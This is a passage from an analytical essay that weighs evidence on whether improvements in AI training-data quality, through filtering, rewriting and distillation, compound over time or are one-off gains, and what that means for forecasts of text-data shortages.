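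The figure of 51% comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website that describes the most direct experiment on the question. The researchers took public model recipes and training datasets from 2019 to 2025, from OpenAI's GPT-2 and the OpenWebText dataset to OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb. They trained small models on different combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51 a year, while better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 a year.

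The two gains overlap more than the essay suggests. It calls them mostly independent, but if they were, combining them should give a factor of about 44. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave a saving of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. If the two gains were each measured separately from the 2019 starting point, a developer who already had the 2025 recipe would gain a factor of only about 4 from the 2025 data, or 26% a year.

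A larger problem is that the longest runs used 10^19 operations, 50 million times fewer than the largest training runs. The researchers suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They add that most of the datasets are selected from Common Crawl, so this kind of progress draws on "a finite stock". Progress was also uneven. The Pile scored much worse than OpenWebText, although it is larger and more varied, apparently because its legal opinions, patents and code didn't help on the benchmarks.

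Other evidence for compounding is less direct. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience that recent years have brought few important algorithmic improvements and that better data has mattered far more than most of them. Anson Ho, in an essay on software progress for Epoch AI, finds this plausible and points to the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data. His best guess is that software progress of all kinds, including better data, cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. But he doubts that data alone explains this pace, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on machine-written text still found very fast progress.

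Much of this spending also goes on things other than selecting web text, such as practice environments for reasoning training. Ho's most striking example is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute, but someone first had to train the teacher on the full dataset. Distillation therefore does little to reduce the text needed by the developers of the most capable models, who are the first to face a shortage.

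The rapid progress also has a rival explanation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. The benefit of that change grows with compute, so a rise in efficiency may come mainly from developers scaling up an old idea rather than finding new ones. The paper leaves data for later work, so it doesn't show how much of the overall trend comes from better text. It does show that rapid annual progress is weak evidence that data is improving rapidly.

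Even a real compounding gain in quality might not change the forecast. Developers increased the size of their training sets by a factor of 2.4 a year while text quality was improving, so the trend in demand already includes the effect of past improvements. Continued improvement at the same rate is no reason to expect slower growth. For the forecast to change, quality would have to improve faster than before, or developers would have to start using the gains to slow the growth of their training sets.

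### The case that they are one-off

Filters have continued to improve, so the gain from filtering has not been strictly one-off. DCLM-Baseline had a multiplier of 2.6 over its pool in 2024. BETR then improved on DCLM's filter by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 when its developers aimed it at benchmarks other than the test set. Reflection AI's classifier improved on DCLM's filter by a factor of 1.35, or about 15% a year since DCLM. These measurements used different tests, and companies may have better, undisclosed filters. Still, 15% is very little compared with demand that grows by 150%.

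Curation would help even less if its gains shrink with scale, because text runs out only in the largest runs. In the BETR experiments, the best share of a pool to keep grew with compute. Extended to 5 × 10^28 operations, where Epoch AI expects the stock of text to be fully used, the fitted trend implies keeping 63% of DCLM-RefinedWeb and all of Nemotron-CC. A filter that keeps most of its pool can't have a large multiplier over that pool. The percentages mean little because the extrapolation goes more than five orders of magnitude beyond the runs used to fit the trend, but the direction agrees with Mohri and colleagues' results on repeated text.

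Rewriting is a better candidate for recurring gains because developers can write new versions of a page without limit. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, which Villalobos and colleagues convert to 36.5 trillion a year. The experiments described earlier measured only one round of rewriting, usually by a model trained on outside text, and do not show that a second or third round would bring the same gain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites evidence that naive repeated training on a model's own output leads to a plateau or even decline. It also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which models use extra compute to answer millions of users and the best answers become training text slightly beyond the original model's ability. These gains could compound, at least where answers can be checked reliably.

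The remaining objection is that selection can't supply facts missing from the kept pages. A multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches a score, and a model may reach it quickly by learning common material well without ever seeing rare material. Trivia results are consistent with this. DCLM-Baseline had no advantage on TriviaQA or WebQuestions in the longest runs, and selecting pages for PIQA roughly halved the TriviaQA score with the same number of training tokens.

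But the loss depends on the filter. BETR achieved a multiplier of about 3 on TriviaQA when its targets included trivia questions, presumably because it then kept more of the pages that answer them. Still, no filter can keep every page that some future question will need. Search tools can partly make up for this because, as Epoch AI notes, facts that a model can look up become less important to collect for training.
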